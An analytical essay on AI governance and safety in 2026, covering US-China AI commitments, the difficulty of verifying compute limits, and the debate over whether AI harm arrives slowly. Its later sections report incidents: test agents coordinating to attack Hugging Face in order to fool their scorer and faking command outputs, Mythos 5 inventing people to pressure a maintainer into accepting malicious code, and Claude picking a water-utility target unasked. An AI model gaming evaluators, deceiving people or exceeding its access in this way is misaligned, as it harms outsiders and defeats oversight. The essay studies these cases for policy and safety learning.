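Governments have so far put more effort into slowing each other's AI development than into slowing their own. The United States tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and that it exempts technology already published as open source.

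The best safety argument for such controls is that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. In the race that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled, a larger lead did make the leader safer when all the competitors knew their relative positions. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a lead can add to the danger when the rivals are very hostile. In its model, each state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A capable state that is slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe version if that is its only way to win, while one that is far behind gives up.

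Chip controls could therefore make a race safer if they put China far behind, but more dangerous if they leave it close behind and angry. American officials can't easily choose between these outcomes because they don't know how quickly China will learn to make better chips itself.

In the same model, safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example, the rivals are only mildly hostile, and one is ahead. If the newest version of the technology has a 21% chance of causing a disaster when a state deploys it, both can settle on waiting. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both rush to deploy, and with the example's other numbers, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the danger, and this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile. So the United States and China probably have less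 to fear from sharing safety methods than friendlier rivals would, but an agreement on when to deploy would make sharing safer.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The clearest commitments came from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. In a fact sheet, the White House announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two commitments and adds that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on preventing crises "as soon as possible". A few hours before the White House published its fact sheet, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

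*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which are nearly identical. The American version calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The next talks are to be held "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. Neither commitment limits what anyone may build.

The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Governments set a precedent five months after Chernobyl, when they adopted a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear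 accident if the radiation could affect safety in another country, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. An AI channel needs a similar rule, because a government embarrassed by an accident will be tempted to decide that it wasn't serious enough to report.

The results of the Shenzhen summit on November 19 are less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account presents this as Xi's proposal, not an agreement, and doesn't mention military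 decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included Bessent's version.

In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but the evidence for it is weaker, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

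### What inspectors would have to see

Countries often fail to control weapons even when both sides would save money by doing so. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explain that inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a country won't let them see so much that they learn how to defeat it. This balance is easiest to strike when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and a country keeps it apart from the rest of its economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, since offices and armies may use the same model.

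Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to spot because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect without revealing anything new. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips could add to the evidence. A country could also keep the computers that train its most advanced models apart from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

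This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The leading companies sell general models to the public, and a data centre that serves customers today can train a more powerful model next month. A satellite can show the building and how much heat it gives off, but not which of these jobs the chips are doing. Inspectors checking a limit on training would need to know at least:

- where the large groups of AI chips are, and whether any are missing
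- whether the chips are training a model or running one
- how much computation each training run has used
- what the finished model can do, which they could learn only by testing it
- how far the developer is letting AI carry out its own research

The first of these is fairly easy, but the last is very hard because it concerns how people and programs divide their work inside a company. Better methods could also let developers train with fewer chips or across many small sites. Katzke and Futerman accept that either change would make an agreement harder to check.

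A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be even harder to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. Its owner could also remove the need for approval with a software update on the first day of a war.

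## Whether harm comes slowly enough to learn from

Even where inspectors can't prevent an accident, people can learn from it afterwards. The Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and in 1954 two of them broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked. The Comet went back into service in 1958 with a new design, and competing American manufacturers also learned from the findings.

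Learning from accidents works only if society can survive the early ones and people can fix the dangerous machine before it is used everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough to allow this.

### Why a new technology takes decades to matter

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as the language model. *Innovation* turns a method into a product. *Adoption* is the decision by one person or firm to use the product, and *diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the firms, institutions and habits of a society. A method can improve very quickly, but the later stages take as long as people need to change how they work.

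Their main precedent is electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently and giving workers more freedom. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experimenting.

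Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also point out that self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, while the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

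For the economy as a whole, they prefer to measure AI's spread by hours of use rather than by number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Measured by hours, they think AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, even though a smaller share of adults, 20%, had started using a PC within three years of its launch.

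The argument about speed matters for safety because Narayanan and Kapoor think harm comes mainly from using AI, not from developing it. If they are right, a sudden advance in a laboratory won't cause a sudden rise in harm, and regulators will have years to learn from the first users' mistakes.

### The fastest users

The AI Futures Project replies that this argument applies only to the most careful users, while the least careful ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take months to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many people use AI at work against their employer's policy, so institutional caution doesn't slow them down.

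Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hours applies to these figures too, since a doctor who asks one question a month counts the same as one who asks fifty a day. But hours of use are a poor measure of how much harm the use can do. When President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, several journalists suspected that an official had taken the formula from a chatbot, though the government denied it. If they were right, a few minutes of chatbot use would have affected American trade with most of the world.

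The AI Futures Project also disputes the example of the car. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the twenty years may reflect how much data AI needed at the time rather than a fixed limit. The project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, along with governments and armed forces, and doesn't require most businesses to adopt AI quickly. An AI company can start using a new model as soon as it works, without anyone's permission.

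*AI is not normal technology*, the essay against Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that institutions may be slow but argues that this is a fact about institutions, not about AI. It argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, are better comparisons than the PC. It also points out that surveys of adults leave out companies that build AI into their own software. These are fair criticisms of the forecast. The essay's larger claim, that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one, is also right, but a slow change would at least leave time to learn.

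### The economy and the laboratories so far

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that he agrees. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work is a harder test. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI was very good at self-contained coding problems, but thought its effect on real software engineering was modest and hard to measure. They also pointed out that a social media feed can need around a million lines of hand-written code besides its AI models. A year later, *AI is not normal technology* replied that some companies now write very little code by hand. That shows how much programmers' work has changed, but doesn't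 tell us whether they produce much more useful software.

The change is easiest to see inside the AI companies. The same essay reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. The AI Futures Project quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thinks that speeding up AI research may be the most important use of advanced AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which suggests that this speed-up has begun. A doubled pace doesn't show which side of the dispute is right, because neither expected a sudden jump, but the companies clearly didn't need decades to reorganise around AI.

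The models are also improving quickly. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, as on METR's original chart, a law that took two years to write would apply to models with horizons 64 times as long as those its drafters had studied when they began.

So each side has been right about what it watched most closely, because AI has so far changed the economy slowly and the laboratories quickly. It therefore matters whether AI can cause harm before it has changed the economy much.

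### Attackers don't have to wait

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse relies on better defences rather than on AI spreading slowly.

Attackers began using AI early. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, cites a November 2025 report from Anthropic that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's software to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. On July 1, 2026, the security firm Sysdig described what appeared to be the first ransomware attacker to rely on AI from start to finish.

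The same essay mentions a breach at a Mexican water utility, which the security firm Dragos described in May 2026. Claude did most of the technical work. The attackers had not planned to go after the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude, without being asked, identified it as a prime target and drew up a way to reach it. The attempt failed, but the essay points out that success might have caused physical damage.

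Someone with the continuity view would have expected most of this. Stolen records and ransomware are old crimes, and Kapoor and Narayanan have warned that AI may give attackers a temporary advantage, as the early internet did. Software that picks a new target on its users' behalf fits the discontinuity view better. Someone with that view would also expect AI's abilities to arrive faster than people can prepare for them. A handful of cases can't show how common such attacks have become or whether defenders are keeping up.

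The argument from slow diffusion is weaker when the danger comes from outside an institution and the institution has to change to meet it. A hospital that is slow to adopt new software is safer from badly tested AI, but it is also slow to install security updates, which leaves people exposed to attacks. A machine can now find a software flaw very quickly, but repairing it everywhere still depends on overworked volunteers, purchasing departments and staff who restart the servers.

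### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all of these attacks a person wanted to do harm, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden data.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to get the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers plainly obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining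 the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a handful of agents that had broken out separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a board with more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. Some agents gave up their own tasks to collect information for the others. Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

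The discontinuity view would have predicted much of this. It holds that a capable system will seek information and access because they help with almost any goal, and that copies of a system can divide up the work. It is harder to predict from this view that agents would end their own runs to help the group, since a system is usually expected to try to keep running. The goal was also only to pass a test, and the agents in the investigators' records rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. However, more than 7% of those records, which a human reviewer would also have read, contained command outputs that an agent had faked.

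Other writers saw a familiar kind of failure. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) objected to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy, because such language draws attention away from the people at OpenAI and their inadequate safeguards. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island accident that sufficiently complicated systems will have some accidents however well people run them.

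The continuity view would have predicted that a company in a race would test a powerful system without enough protection and that an outsider would suffer for it. But this case counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that systems that misbehave would fail early tests and their owners would then redesign them. These agents did misbehave in a test, but they did the damage during that test. According to Greenblatt, most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. So this harm came from development, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have prevented it.

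The test conditions make it hard to say how other agents would behave. OpenAI had switched off the refusals that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that roughly a third of the tasks were impossible by accident, which meant many agents could succeed only by cheating. An agent with an achievable task unrelated to hacking might never do anything similar. These conditions help explain why the agents were ready to break into computers, but they explain less well why hundreds of them organised a joint attack on a company that had no part in the test.

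### An attack on a volunteer's software

Later that month it happened again, on a smaller scale, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had set seven models the same kind of challenge 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

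Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts misbehaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other five models' 44 runs. Such large differences suggest that developers can influence this behaviour, though some of the other models may have been less capable of it.

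The conditions were again unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

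It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 treated its victims as real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that finds poor excuses for believing it is in a simulation could find them in real situations too.

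Ordinary precautions stopped the attack, as someone with the continuity view would have predicted. The maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it only in a secure environment. Someone with the discontinuity view would have predicted that an agent might deceive people because this helped with its task, without anyone asking it to. AISI says such deception was largely theoretical until recently. The incident supports both predictions, but it doesn't show how long careful volunteers could keep stopping better agents.

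### What changed afterwards

AISI learned quickly. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on July 28 and published its report a week later. It no longer gives agents open internet access by default, and it began building monitoring that can block actions during a test. In October, AISI (2026) described extensive security work since the incident. It also admitted in its first report that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

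The AI companies had more trouble finding out what had already happened, because an intrusion by an AI agent, unlike a boiler explosion, can go unnoticed for months. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered outsiders' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August, seven months later. In all four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

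Even Hugging Face, which did notice, couldn't identify the attacker. It disclosed the break-in on July 16, and ElcomSoft, a software company, notes that OpenAI identified its own agents as the attacker five days later. If the attacker had been a hostile group, nobody would have come forward.

Politicians largely ignored the warning signs that came before the Hugging Face attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that the Chinese operation of 2025 led to a congressional hearing, but the hearing also had to cover quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document, and few people reacted. After the Hugging Face attack, leaders of a House subcommittee summoned OpenAI to a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve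 its records, both on August 3. The essay suggests that this incident may have got attention partly because the companies themselves stressed how serious it was. Relying on companies to do this is a weak basis for learning, since they can choose to say less next time.

Industry also reacted fast, though not entirely from concern for safety. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading American models, because the government had made their developers limit the models' cyber abilities, so it had used Chinese models instead. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models, but the complaint behind it is a good example of a restriction on AI hindering a defender.

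The law has moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI in November, but it isn't clear that the state's reporting law covers such events. *We have been warned*, a commentary written soon after the break-in, doubts that the attack would have met the threshold for a report in California or New York. It argues for a much lower threshold, because small incidents can teach us about the next ones.

AI also has no equivalent of the investigators who explain air crashes. In the United States, an independent federal board can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers, and it publishes its findings. METR and Redwood Research worked under an agreement with OpenAI that covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether the planned repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR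 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour, which could take weeks or months. Without that step, engineers who know what the agents did can still only guess at what to change.

The Foundation for American Innovation sees the Morris worm of 1988 as a hopeful precedent. The worm, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control, disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later the United States announced its first computer emergency team. But the team began with four part-time workers, and building an international network of such teams took more than 15 years. The Foundation itself says there isn't time to take that long again.

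### Whether small failures teach about large ones

A small boiler bursts for much the same reasons as a large one, so engineers could learn about one from the other. Some of the lessons of July 2026 carry over to stronger models in the same way. Cutting a test off from the internet, keeping agents from communicating and watching them as they work should all help, at least until a model can defeat these measures.

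Lessons about a model's character are less reliable. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. If better training is the reason, developers corrected a serious fault within about three months, and learning from accidents worked very well. If the newer models behave better because they more often recognise a test, the fault may still be there but be harder to see. Repeating the test can't show which explanation is right, because the newer models would do well in either case.

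Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as the one in July. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and took little trouble to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about human investigators.

Perrow thought that society should consider redesigning or giving up any technology whose accidents were both unavoidable and catastrophic, a less comforting conclusion than the phrase "normal accident" now suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that society may decide that the accidents cost less than the redesign, and that each one teaches something. That is reasonable for accidents like those of July 2026, because Hugging Face is still in business and the maintainer rejected the code. But it assumes that the next accident will also leave someone able to investigate.
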